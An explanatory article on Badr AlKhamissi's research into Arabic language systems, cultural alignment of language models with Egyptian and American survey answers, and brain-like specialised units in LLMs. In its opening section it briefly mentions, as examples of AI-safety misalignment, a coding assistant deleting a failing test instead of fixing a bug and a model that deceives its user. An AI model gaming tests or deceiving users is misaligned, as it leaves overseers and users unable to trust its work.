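# Badr AlKhamissi on the cultural alignment of language models and on language models as models of the brain

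## Who is Badr AlKhamissi, and what does "alignment" mean in this research?

Badr AlKhamissi is a PhD candidate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, who studies how far large language models resemble people. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. AlKhamissi asks whose values these models' answers reflect and whether the models process language as human brains do. He has written nearly all of this work with colleagues.

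AlKhamissi's research uses "alignment" in two senses, both different from its meaning in AI safety. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given population. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by comparing models' survey answers with those of real Egyptians and Americans. Brain alignment is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded human brain activity for the same text. It is one case of representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs in similar ways. In AI safety, alignment means that an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is not aligned in this sense.

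A model can have one of these properties without the others. It could match the survey answers of Cairo's residents to the percentage point and still deceive its user, or predict brain recordings very well and still write malware on request. Cultural and brain alignment measure resemblance, which is not always desirable, because a model that matches a population's opinions also matches its prejudices.

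### Arabic, from vowel marks to hate speech

According to the speaker biography for his talk *Reasoning with Brain-Like Specialization*, AlKhamissi earned a degree in computer science at the American University in Cairo and a master's in computational cognitive neuroscience at Goldsmiths, University of London. Before EPFL, he was a research intern at Sony AI and an AI resident at Meta AI. Much of his published work from those years concerns Arabic.

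Arabic script has letters for consonants and long vowels, but writers normally leave out diacritics, the small marks that show short vowels and doubled consonants. Readers supply them from context. The letters transliterated as *Elm* can mean "he knew", "he taught", "knowledge" or "flag", depending on the missing marks, and one program for analysing Arabic word forms produces at least 13 versions of the word. A text-to-speech system has to choose one before it can pronounce the word.

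AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Gabr (2020), in *Deep Diacritization*, built a network that restores the marks. A conventional network reads a sentence as one string of characters. Theirs has one part that reads the sequence of words to work out the context, and another that uses this context to label the letters of each word separately, choosing among 15 options for each letter, including no mark. Because the second part can process all the words at the same time, the longest chain of steps is roughly the number of words plus the number of letters per word, instead of the two multiplied together. For 20 words of up to 13 letters, the limits the team set in testing, that means about 33 steps instead of 260. A simplified version processed about 35,000 words a second, against about 2,500 for a comparable character-by-character network, and made fewer mistakes. On the standard benchmark, the team's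 best system got 5.34% of words wrong, compared with 7.69% for the previous best.

The team also examined how much weight the network gave to each of the other words in a sentence when it marked a letter. Many word endings in Arabic depend on grammatical case, and the network often gave most weight to the word that determines the case. But when the same grammatical rule applied twice in a passage, it sometimes gave as much weight or more to the wrong word. In *A Context-Contrastive Inference Approach To Partial Diacritization* (2024), ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi worked with human readers and found that partly marked text is often easier to read than fully marked text. They proposed adding marks only where a system's prediction changes when it is given the surrounding sentence.

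Spoken Arabic raises a different problem because it varies from country to country, and speakers of distant dialects may not understand each other. Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification (NADI) is a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. In *NADI 2021*, Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked teams to identify which of 21 Arab countries or 100 provinces a tweet came from, with separate tasks for dialect and for the formal standard language.

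In *Adapting MARBERT for Improved Arabic Dialect Identification* (2021), AlKhamissi, Gabr and colleagues started from MARBERT, a model already trained on a billion Arabic tweets, and trained several variants of it. Some adjusted the whole network, while others kept the original weights fixed and trained only small added layers, called adapters, to preserve what MARBERT had learned. Some variants could also use all 12 of the network's layers to make a prediction, rather than only the last. The final system multiplied the variants' probabilities together. On the test set for country-level dialects, it achieved a macro F1 score of 32.26%, against 29.14% for MARBERT alone. Macro F1 combines how often a system's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds, then averages over countries, giving each equal weight.

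The tweets are short and many phrases belong to every dialect, which helps explain the low score of 32%. The system tended to confuse neighbouring countries, such as Tunisia and Libya or Qatar and Bahrain. It also guessed Egyptian and Saudi too often, because those countries dominated the training data. Egypt had 4,283 examples, compared with 172 for Somalia. Bias in a model's output caused by imbalanced training data is also a central worry in the later work on culture.

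For another shared task, AlKhamissi and Diab (2022), in *Meta AI at Arabic Hate Speech 2022*, built a classifier that judges whether a tweet is offensive, whether it is hate speech, and, if so, which of six kinds. They trained models on all three tasks together, added a step that corrects inconsistent answers, and pooled the results. The system reached a macro F1 of 82.7% on hate-speech detection, compared with a baseline of 80.0%.

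AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *ToKen* that detecting hate speech requires common sense, knowledge of stereotypes and a feel for social nuance, which differs between cultures. They broke the judgement into smaller parts and also trained their model on datasets of everyday reasoning. With only 16 labelled examples, their model beat the baseline by 17.83 percentage points.

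By 2023 general-purpose chatbots could attempt many of these tasks without special training. That year AlKhamissi wrote *Taqyim* with Zaid Alyafeai and four others. His page on dblp, a bibliography of computer science papers, lists it as an evaluation of ChatGPT models on Arabic language tasks.

### Facts and reasoning

At Meta AI, AlKhamissi turned to more general questions. A knowledge base is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (Cairo, capital of, Egypt). It takes people a lot of work to build and maintain, whereas a language model learns many facts from its training text. In *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues (2022) named five requirements a model would have to meet before it could replace a knowledge base.

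- **Access.** A user must be able to get a stored fact out. Databases have query languages for this. Models need prompts, and a small change in a prompt can change the answer.
- **Editing.** Facts go out of date, and a model may also have memorised private information that someone needs to remove. In a database this means changing one entry. In a model, facts lie spread across the weights, so that correcting one may disturb others.
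- **Consistency.** Two wordings of one question should get one answer. A database maps "Albert Einstein was born in" and "the hometown of Albert Einstein is" to a single entry, while the models of the time could name two cities. They could also accept both "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly". Consistency is not the same as truth, since a system can be reliably wrong.
- **Reasoning.** From the facts that Cairo is in Egypt and Egypt is in Africa, the system should conclude that Cairo is in Africa.
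- **Explainability and interpretability.** The review separates the two. Explainability concerns whether people can make sense of an output after the fact, and interpretability concerns the internal mechanisms that produced it.

Causal tracing, one of the editing methods in the review, finds where a model stores a fact. Researchers disrupt the model's processing so that it loses the right answer, then restore one piece of internal activity at a time and note which restoration brings the answer back. They can then rewrite the weights at that spot. *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024), which AlKhamissi co-wrote, found that such edits can have side effects. After edits, the five models tested assigned lower confidence to facts about Asian and African people, and changing someone's place of birth or citizenship could make a model less accurate about that person's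 field of work.

Other researchers used the five requirements as a checklist. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) deals mainly with access and includes a preliminary test of reasoning.

AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues reported that the best models in 2022 could not chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps. They left open whether the models were reasoning at all or merely imitating how people write when they reason. Two further projects at Meta AI used OPT, a family of openly released models, to examine what training contributes.

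*ALERT* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper by AlKhamissi and eight others, compared three versions of OPT on 20 datasets covering ten reasoning skills. One version had no extra training, another had extra training on questions and answers, and the third had extra training on questions and answers with written explanations. The explanations raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model by 15.22% and that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 3.89%. Training on questions and answers alone sometimes made a model worse.

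To test whether the models had learned to reason or had just seen similar material, the team compared the vocabulary of the training and test data. They found no strong link between overlap and improvement. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but it isn't decisive, because two datasets can share a style of puzzle without sharing many words. Training helped with analogies and with inferring the most likely explanation of an event, but not with common sense. The models also came to rely on the format of their training prompts and did less well with other formats, though explanations reduced this problem.

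In *OPT-R*, AlKhamissi, Verma and colleagues (2023) then tested 27 combinations of model size, training and prompt style on 57 unfamiliar tasks. Explanations brought a slight but consistent gain overall. Explanations in the prompt's worked examples helped models without the extra training but made no significant difference to those that had it. The effect again varied widely by skill. Explanations in training improved numerical reasoning by 20.4% and analogical reasoning by 13.9%, while some skills gained nothing or got worse.

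These results are out of date, since current models reason at length before they answer, look up facts with search tools and prove new theorems. The unevenness is still interesting because it suggests that "reasoning" in a language model is several abilities that can vary separately. Neuroscientists had already come to a similar view of the human brain.

### EPFL and the networks of the brain

AlKhamissi's doctoral supervisors at EPFL are Antoine Bosselut, who works on language models, and Martin Schrimpf, an assistant professor at the Neuro-X Institute. Schrimpf started Brain-Score, a platform for testing how well models match brain activity and behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Martin Schrimpf*. In slides for an EPFL seminar, Schrimpf (2025) wrote that his group aims to use AI to explain the brain and neuroscience to explain AI. AlKhamissi had already worked on topics related to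 neuroscience in 2021, when he co-wrote papers on networks of spiking neurons and on the neuron-like units that emerge in agents trained with rewards, according to dblp.

Most of the brain data in this research comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects this change. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across, and records a signal for each. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons. The blood response lags by several seconds, so fMRI is much better at showing where something happens than when.

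With this method neuroscientists have identified several networks that matter for comparisons with LLMs:

- **The human language network** is a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to matched input that is not language, such as strings of made-up words. Its exact position differs between people, so researchers find it in each participant with a short test called a localizer, which contrasts the two kinds of input. It responds only weakly to arithmetic.
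- **The Multiple Demand network** covers frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. It works harder as a task gets harder, across many kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and holding things in memory.
- **The Theory of Mind network** becomes active when people think about what others believe, want or intend. A common localizer contrasts stories about someone's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, which call for similar logic but involve no other mind.

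Patients with brain damage provide causal evidence for the division. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce or understand sentences, can still do arithmetic and work out what another person is thinking.

This leads to a distinction that recurs in AlKhamissi's later work. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason, understand people and apply knowledge of the world. Yu and colleagues had published examples of formal competence without functional competence. They told a model from the GPT-3 series that a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, and it wrongly replied, in perfect English, that 29 were left. In another puzzle, Olivia leaves a room before Isabella moves an apple from a blue chest to a green basket. Asked where Isabella thinks Olivia will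 look for the apple, the model chose the basket, although Olivia never saw the apple move. In a person, the arithmetic would draw on the Multiple Demand network and the puzzle about Olivia on the Theory of Mind network. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for comparable specialised parts inside LLMs, and the MiCRo model is designed with such parts from the start.

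### How to compute brain alignment

Suppose volunteers read 400 sentences in a scanner. For each voxel in the language network, researchers then have a list of 400 responses, *y*. They give the same sentences to a language model and record the output of one layer, which might have 4,000 units. Each unit is one number in the model's internal activity. This produces a table, *X*, with 400 rows and 4,000 columns. The researchers then look for weights, *w*, that bring the weighted sum of the units, *Xw*, close to the voxel's responses.

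With ten times as many units as sentences, ordinary regression could fit the responses perfectly and learn nothing of use. Ridge regression prevents this by charging for large weights. It picks the *w* that minimises

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

where the first term is the error of the fit, the second is the size of the weights, and λ sets the price of size against error. A larger λ gives a more cautious fit.

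The researchers fit the weights on part of the data, say 320 sentences, and use them to predict the voxel's responses to the other 80. The voxel's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, where 0 means the predictions do not track the recordings at all and 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. The researchers repeat this with other divisions of the sentences and average the scores over voxels and people.

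No model can reach a correlation of 1 in practice because the recordings are noisy. The same person reading the same sentence twice produces two different signals. Many studies therefore divide the raw correlation by an estimated ceiling, the highest correlation the noise allows. The estimate is often based on how well other participants' recordings predict a given participant's. If a model's raw correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, its normalised brain alignment is 0.5.

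## Whose values do language models reflect?

In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the answers of four LLMs with those of Egyptians and Americans. The team included Mai AlKhamissi, from Princeton's anthropology department, and Muhammad ElNokrashy and Mona Diab, who had worked with Badr on Arabic language systems. The human answers came from 1,200 Egyptians and 2,596 Americans interviewed for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of values and beliefs.

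### How the study worked

The team kept 303 people from each country, matching each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Any gap between the countries therefore can't come from a different mix of ages or classes. But the sample leaves out every Egyptian without an American match, so it does not represent Egypt as a whole.

For each person, the model had to adopt a persona, given as a short description. In one prompt, the model has to imagine being a 46-year-old married man from Fayoum who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. According to the prompt, others will read the answer, and the model's goal is to convince them that the answer fits this man.

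The team chose 30 of the survey's 259 questions, on subjects such as trust, politics, security, religion and migration. They did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question from a short description. They translated these into Arabic by machine, and native speakers corrected the result. Each model answered every version five times for each persona, giving 181,800 answers per language and country. The team used the most common of each five answers.

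Some of the reworded survey questions differ in meaning from the originals. The WVS asked Egyptians which groups they would not like to have as neighbours, while one of ChatGPT's versions asks how important it is to have neighbours who are immigrants or foreign workers.

Three of the models have 13 billion parameters. Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat mostly on English, AceGPT-Chat is a version of that model with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL was trained on a more even mix of languages. The fourth model, GPT-3.5, is much larger and was trained mostly on English.

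The study used two scores. If the model picks option *m*, the person picked option *p*, and the question has *k* options, then

hard score = 1 if *m* = *p*, and 0 otherwise

soft score = 1 − |*m* − *p*| / (*k* − 1)

If the model picks 2 on a four-point scale and the person picked 4, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Partial credit makes sense only for ordered options, so the soft score requires an exact match when the options have no order or the person said "don't know". Each reported score is an average over all questions and personas, out of 100.

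The soft score favours answers near the middle of a scale. A model that always picks 2 on a four-point scale scores 67 if people spread their answers evenly, but only 50 if half of them choose 1 and half choose 4. A country whose people often choose the ends of scales will therefore look harder to match, regardless of how much the model has learned about it.

The team also dropped every case in which an Egyptian and their American counterpart had given the same answer. Such cases can't show whether a model tells the two cultures apart. But models score about equally well for both countries on these cases, so dropping them widens any gap between the two scores. With all answers, the average soft score is 50.7 for Egypt and 58.5 for the US, a gap of 7.7 points. Dropping the shared answers widens the gap to 11.9 points.

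### What the scores show

After this filtering, the average soft score was 47.16 for Egypt and 59.07 for the US, and the average hard score was 27.03 for Egypt and 33.78 for the US. The table gives each model's soft score, then its hard score.

| Model | Egypt, English prompt | Egypt, Arabic prompt | US, English prompt | US, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 / 23.42 | 50.15 / 28.56 | 65.95 / 40.22 | 63.77 / 38.36 |
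| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 / 28.83 | 49.49 / 30.60 | 54.55 / 29.94 | 51.12 / 25.45 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 / 25.61 | 44.67 / 23.34 | 63.90 / 37.40 | 62.29 / 36.03 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 / 28.75 | 46.69 / 27.10 | 53.20 / 28.30 | 57.75 / 34.51 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote that all four models were closer to the Americans, which is true by the soft score. By the hard score, averaged over both languages, AceGPT-Chat was closer to the Egyptians, with 29.72 against 27.69. It matched Egyptians' answers exactly more often than Americans', but when it missed, it missed Egyptians' answers by more, as one would expect if Egyptians chose the ends of scales more often. The published averages don't show whether Egyptians did so.

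The abstract also states that models align better with a culture when the prompt is in its dominant language. Only GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat did so on both surveys and by both scores. LLaMA-2-Chat did better in English even when imitating Egyptians, which the team attributed to a lack of Arabic training data. mT0-XXL did better in Arabic when imitating Americans, and on the Egyptian survey its two scores gave conflicting results. Without the filtering, GPT-3.5's soft-score gain from Arabic on the Egyptian survey shrinks from 3.07 points to 0.76.

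The abstract's other main claim is that the mix of languages used to train models affects their cultural alignment. The best test of this is to compare AceGPT-Chat with LLaMA-2-Chat, the model it came from. Training on Arabic raised the soft score for Egypt by 4.8 points with Arabic prompts and lowered it by 1.8 with English ones. The soft score for the US fell by 9.4 points with English prompts and 11.2 with Arabic ones. The team concluded that the model had lost some of its knowledge of American culture.

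Inconsistent answers could explain part of the fall, because a model that changes its answer with the wording will match any population less well. Across the four wordings of each question, AceGPT-Chat was the least consistent model, at 62% in English compared with 79% for LLaMA-2-Chat. The four models rank in the same order on consistency as on their match to Americans, though four models are too few to prove a link.

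Averaged over models, languages and countries, the soft score rose with social class and education. It was also higher for men than for women and for older people than for younger ones. The class trend is based on reasonable sample sizes, with 25 lower-class and 90 working-class personas per country. The lowest education group has only seven per country and the under-20 group has six, which are too few to support strong conclusions.

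### Anthropological prompting

The team's proposed remedy, anthropological prompting, borrows from fieldwork, in which anthropologists spend long periods with the people they study. The prompt gives the model seven points to consider before it answers, including the difference between an insider's and an outsider's view, the persona's family ties and income, and the principle that no culture ranks above another. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning from the persona's perspective and picks an option.

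The team tested this on GPT-3.5, with English prompts and the Egyptian survey. The soft score rose from 0.4834 to 0.5102 and the hard score from 0.2443 to 0.2838. The scores also became more even across classes and education levels. The ordinary prompt had the advantage of a vote over five answers, while the new one produced only one.

The gain is about as large as the one GPT-3.5 got from switching to Arabic. The study did not test having the model reason first without the anthropological advice, so the reasoning alone may explain the gain. Later results are mixed. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) tried the method on three small models and found it "relatively inconsistent" compared with simpler prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method brought the overall spread of answers closer to the human one but matched fewer individuals. Researchers still use the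 method as a baseline, for example in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026).

### Do newer models still lean American?

All four models are now obsolete, but the general pattern has outlasted them. The 2024 study always gave the model a persona, so it measured how well a model imitates people. Other researchers have tested models without telling them whom to imitate. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, found that five GPT models gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with six countries and found that the US was the closest match overall.

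Egypt remains difficult for language models. *ACE-Align* (2026) measured one model on 14 countries before trying to improve it, and Egypt scored lowest, at 72.87, compared with 84.04 for the US. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence that does not depend on surveys. It tested 16 models in Arabic on tasks such as writing stories and filling in missing words. Even models trained only on Arabic favoured names, foods and other things associated with the West.

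Better language skills do not reliably fix this. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills also matched local opinion better, but the OpenAI and OLMo families showed no consistent link.

The most direct update of the 2024 study is by Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country, with Egypt among the countries. They measured how far each change of prompt moved a model from its default English answer towards the human answers, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. Translating the question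 made almost no difference, with average effects ranging from 0.012 towards the human answers to 0.034 away from them.

Asking the model to answer as a person from the country worked better. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer worked better still, except with Claude, where the two prompts tied. For GPT-5.4, the prediction prompt reduced the original distance by about a fifth. Predictions improved most on religion and least on trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. Eight of the 30 questions in the 2024 study were about trust, a subject on which models still do poorly.

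Specialised Arabic models have not solved the problem either. In the three Arabic-speaking countries, the prediction prompt moved the answers of all four general models closer to the human answers, but it moved those of Jais-2, an Arabic model with only 8 billion parameters, slightly further away.

Prompt language has a larger effect in some other tests, though the effect still depends on the model. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) rated models' responses from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they were for Arab culture. On vice and prohibited subjects, GPT-5 scored 3.60 in Arabic and 2.13 in English. Gemini 3.1 scored higher in Arabic in all seven categories, but Qwen3-30B scored higher in English in six.

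Asking questions in Arabic can even shrink the difference between a model's answers as different nationalities. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model that gives each answer option a probability and never writes text. With no persona, its answers were closer to its American personas' answers than to its Saudi personas'. Switching from an American to a Saudi persona moved the answers 87% of the published distance between the two countries when the questions were in English, and 62% when they were in Arabic. JEV's makers trained it mainly on English, so this resembles the earlier result for LLaMA-2-Chat.

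### Do the scores survive a change of format?

A survey score is of little use if it depends on how the researcher formats the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

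In another test, researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a life in one country or another. It favoured some nationalities when it had to choose, but when the researchers added a "no preference" option, it picked that every time.

Khan and colleagues also shortened the persona instruction from the 2024 study so that it named only a country. The models' answers were then 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. This ratio probably exaggerates the failure, since national averages naturally lie closer together than single sets of answers. It is also little evidence about full personas or anthropological prompting, because they tested neither in this experiment.

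A model's measured values also depend on how its answers are chosen. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had a small Mistral model reason before answering and measured its distance from American opinion. Averaging over many sampled answers gave a distance of 0.022, which made the model look fairly American. Taking the most likely text at each step gave 0.188, which put the same model further from American opinion than any country in the comparison. The distance between Germany and Iran is 0.069.

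Libovický then looked at how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans on average was far from human in how its answers were related. The 2024 scores can't detect this difference because they treat each question separately.

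Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the apparent difference between 12 models was noise. They added the variation from repeated runs to the variation from rewording the prompt, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 cases. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative could move a model as far on a map of world values as some countries are from each other. Yet all ten models they could place on the map were in the half associated with self-expression, which agrees with earlier findings of a Western lean.

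Several methods, including one without a survey, support the 2024 finding that models fit American or Western culture better than Arab culture. The effects of prompt language and anthropological prompting seem less reliable, because they were mostly between two and five points, and changes of format can easily produce differences that large. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), for example, one plainer prompt improved alignment by 11.7 points, although the main conclusions held across five formats. The paper's personas helped slightly for India and the US but tended to hurt for the UK and South Africa.

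The 2024 team guarded against some of this by asking each question in four wordings and collecting repeated answers, but they did not vary the order of the options.

### Whose values should they reflect?

AlKhamissi and colleagues preferred the term "cultural trends" to "bias" when describing models. They argued that "bias" has negative connotations outside mathematics, while a model that leans towards one population's views is not necessarily dangerous or stereotyping. They still used "bias" in one of the paper's headings, "Anglocentric Bias in LLMs". The neutral term also fits poorly with their ethics statement, where they warn that systems out of line with cultural values fail or harm the people they should help.

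They mainly recommended more balanced multilingual training data. They also stressed that there is no single Egyptian archetype, so they compared models with individuals instead of a national average. Their prompts used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not speak in daily life, and they expected a model with enough training in Egyptian dialect to do better with prompts in that dialect.

The paper favours models that can represent many kinds of people. It does not settle what a model should do when most people in a user's country hold a prejudice, or when the user disagrees with the majority.

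Badr AlKhamissi has since had a part in building Apertus, an openly released multilingual model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. He is one of the many co-authors of its technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), but the report does not list him among the core team, advisors or three leads. His supervisor, Antoine Bosselut, is one of the leads.

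### "Hire Your Anthropologist!"

A year after the survey study, three of its four authors questioned the thinking behind it. Mai AlKhamissi and Yunze Xiao share first authorship of *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), with Badr AlKhamissi third and Mona Diab last. It is a position paper about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, and it sorts them by how they treat culture:

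- **Knowledge:** facts and traditions, such as foods and holidays.
- **Preference:** shared values and opinions, usually from surveys. The 2024 study belongs here.
- **Dynamics:** something people do in a particular situation, which changes with the speaker, the audience and the occasion.
- **Bias:** stereotypes and the harm they cause.

The authors argue that most well-known benchmarks rely on the first two and so reduce culture to fixed facts and opinions. They find six faults:

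- Many benchmarks draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, which mostly reflect Western, male, urban users.
- They treat countries as cultures. One benchmark uses Arabic to stand for "Middle Eastern culture".
- They let a few annotators, the people who label the data, speak for a whole group.
- They squeeze moral judgements into rating scales or yes-or-no answers.
- They take the majority's answer as correct and discard disagreement as noise.
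- They remove the history, tone and power relations that give a situation its meaning.

The review is qualitative, and its selection of benchmarks is loose in places. For example, it includes CoCo-LM, a method for training language models that does not test culture. The faults it describes are still real, and the 2024 study has some of them. The study treats two countries, Egypt and the US, as cultures, relies on survey options and gives no context beyond the persona. It does better on the other faults, because the WVS interviewed samples of the population and the team scored models against individuals, including those who disagreed with the majority.

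The paper is blunter about attempts to fix models with prompts. It calls both anthropological prompting and the country prompts that Tao and colleagues tested promising in controlled settings, but says they keep the "flawed premise" that surveys or clever prompts can distil culture. Elsewhere it praises the 2024 study as an example of computer scientists and social scientists working together from start to finish.

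Its main remedy is that kind of collaboration. It recommends that social scientists help lead every stage, from defining the problem to interpreting the results. Communities should help design realistic scenarios in which researchers can observe how a model handles competing norms. Nationality should be one layer among several. For example, a test might compare what "freedom" means in law, in religion, among activists and in everyday talk. Annotators should be able to explain their judgments and disagree, and the benchmark should record their disagreements.

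Some of this work has begun. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned World Values Survey questions into dilemmas about what to do, because direct questions often draw neutral answers. But scenarios can be as unstable as surveys. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, and asking the models for reasons first significantly changed their preferences on three of six dimensions. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* does not test whether its own remedies would give steadier results.

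The 2024 scores still hold under this critique, but they support a narrower conclusion. The team had used them as a proxy for how much a model knows about a culture. If surveys can't capture a culture, the scores measure only how well a model guesses particular people's answers to 30 questions. That still matters to anyone who uses LLMs in place of survey respondents, because a model that guesses Americans' answers better than Egyptians' will give a less accurate picture of Egypt than of the United States.

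## Do language models have specialised parts, as the brain does?

In the human brain, one network handles language, while others handle difficult problems and reasoning about other people's thoughts. A standard LLM is not designed with such divisions. All its layers have the same structure, and what each unit does depends on training. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised units in LLMs using the localizers that neuroscientists use on people.

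### Finding the language units

The language localizer contrasts 240 sentences of 12 words with 240 strings of 12 made-up words. One of the sentences is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one of the strings begins "ot momp vo detlerence". The team gave both sets to each model, recorded every unit at the output of every layer, and computed Welch's t-statistic for each unit:

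*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/240 + *s*₂²/240)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activity for sentences and for non-words, and *s*₁² and *s*₂² are the variances. A unit gets a high *t* if sentences activate it more than non-words do and the gap is large compared with the unit's usual variation.

The team ranked all the units by *t* and kept the highest. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units and the top 0.125% about 164. Some units always rank highest, so this procedure returns a "language network" for any model, and the evidence for specialisation has to come from what those units do.

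### Switching the units off

The team studied 18 models and tested the language units in ten of them, from GPT-2 Large to LLaMA-2-13B. They set these units to zero and ran the models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym tests grammar. BLiMP uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where only one sentence is correct. GLUE tests broader understanding, such as whether a review is positive. For comparison, the team also switched off the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three random selections.

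The table averages the published scores over the ten models and three benchmarks.

| Share of units switched off | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

For the smallest ablation, the team reported an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.8 for language-selective units and 0.1 for random ones. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Removing 1% of LLaMA-2-13B's units lowered its BLiMP score from 84.8 to 51.4, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

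All the intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing the top 1% of its language units, Mistral-7B continued it with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but after losing the same number of randomly chosen units, it still produced "the lazy dog".

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when the team removed 46 units, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two points when they removed 163. Within GLUE, scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and on judging sentiment than on two tasks that involve inference.

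### Do the units behave like the human language network?

Neuroscientists have measured how the human language network responds to four kinds of text:

- ordinary sentences
- scrambled lists of real words, which have word meanings but no grammar
- "Jabberwocky" sentences such as "after the bonter melivered the perlen", which have grammar but few real words
- scrambled non-words, which have neither

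The human language network responds most to sentences, less to word lists and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on text that the team had not used to select them, and random units did not. The team had selected the units because they responded more to sentences than to non-words, so that difference is unsurprising. The units' intermediate responses to word lists and Jabberwocky are better evidence that they resemble the human network, as are their weaker responses to equations and C++ code.

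The team also used the language units to predict recordings from the human language network, with the regression method described earlier. Small sets of these units predicted the recordings better than random sets of the same size. The advantage was statistically significant only for sets of up to 0.0625% of a model's units on one dataset and up to 0.25% on the other. At larger sizes, random sets did about as well, which suggests that information useful for predicting brain activity is spread widely through the models.

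Severe aphasia can leave a person's reasoning intact, but a model without its language units failed at everything, because text is its only input and it could no longer interpret any question.

### Reasoning and social units

The team then tried localizers for two other brain networks on ten instruction-trained models. To find counterparts of the Multiple Demand network, they contrasted 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. For the Theory of Mind network, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or records.

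If a model has specialised reasoning units, removing them should hurt its performance most on hard mathematics problems. Only three of the ten models showed this pattern. In four, removing the social units lowered accuracy on questions about false beliefs more than removing random units did. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 79% to 64% on those questions without its social units, and to 70% without a random set. But Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 51% to 18% in both cases.

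*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these two tests on 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. It used three benchmarks for each ability and added a second control, the units least active during the localizer task. Removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls. On the MATH benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units from the arithmetic localizer hurt performance on social questions more than removing the units from the social localizer did.

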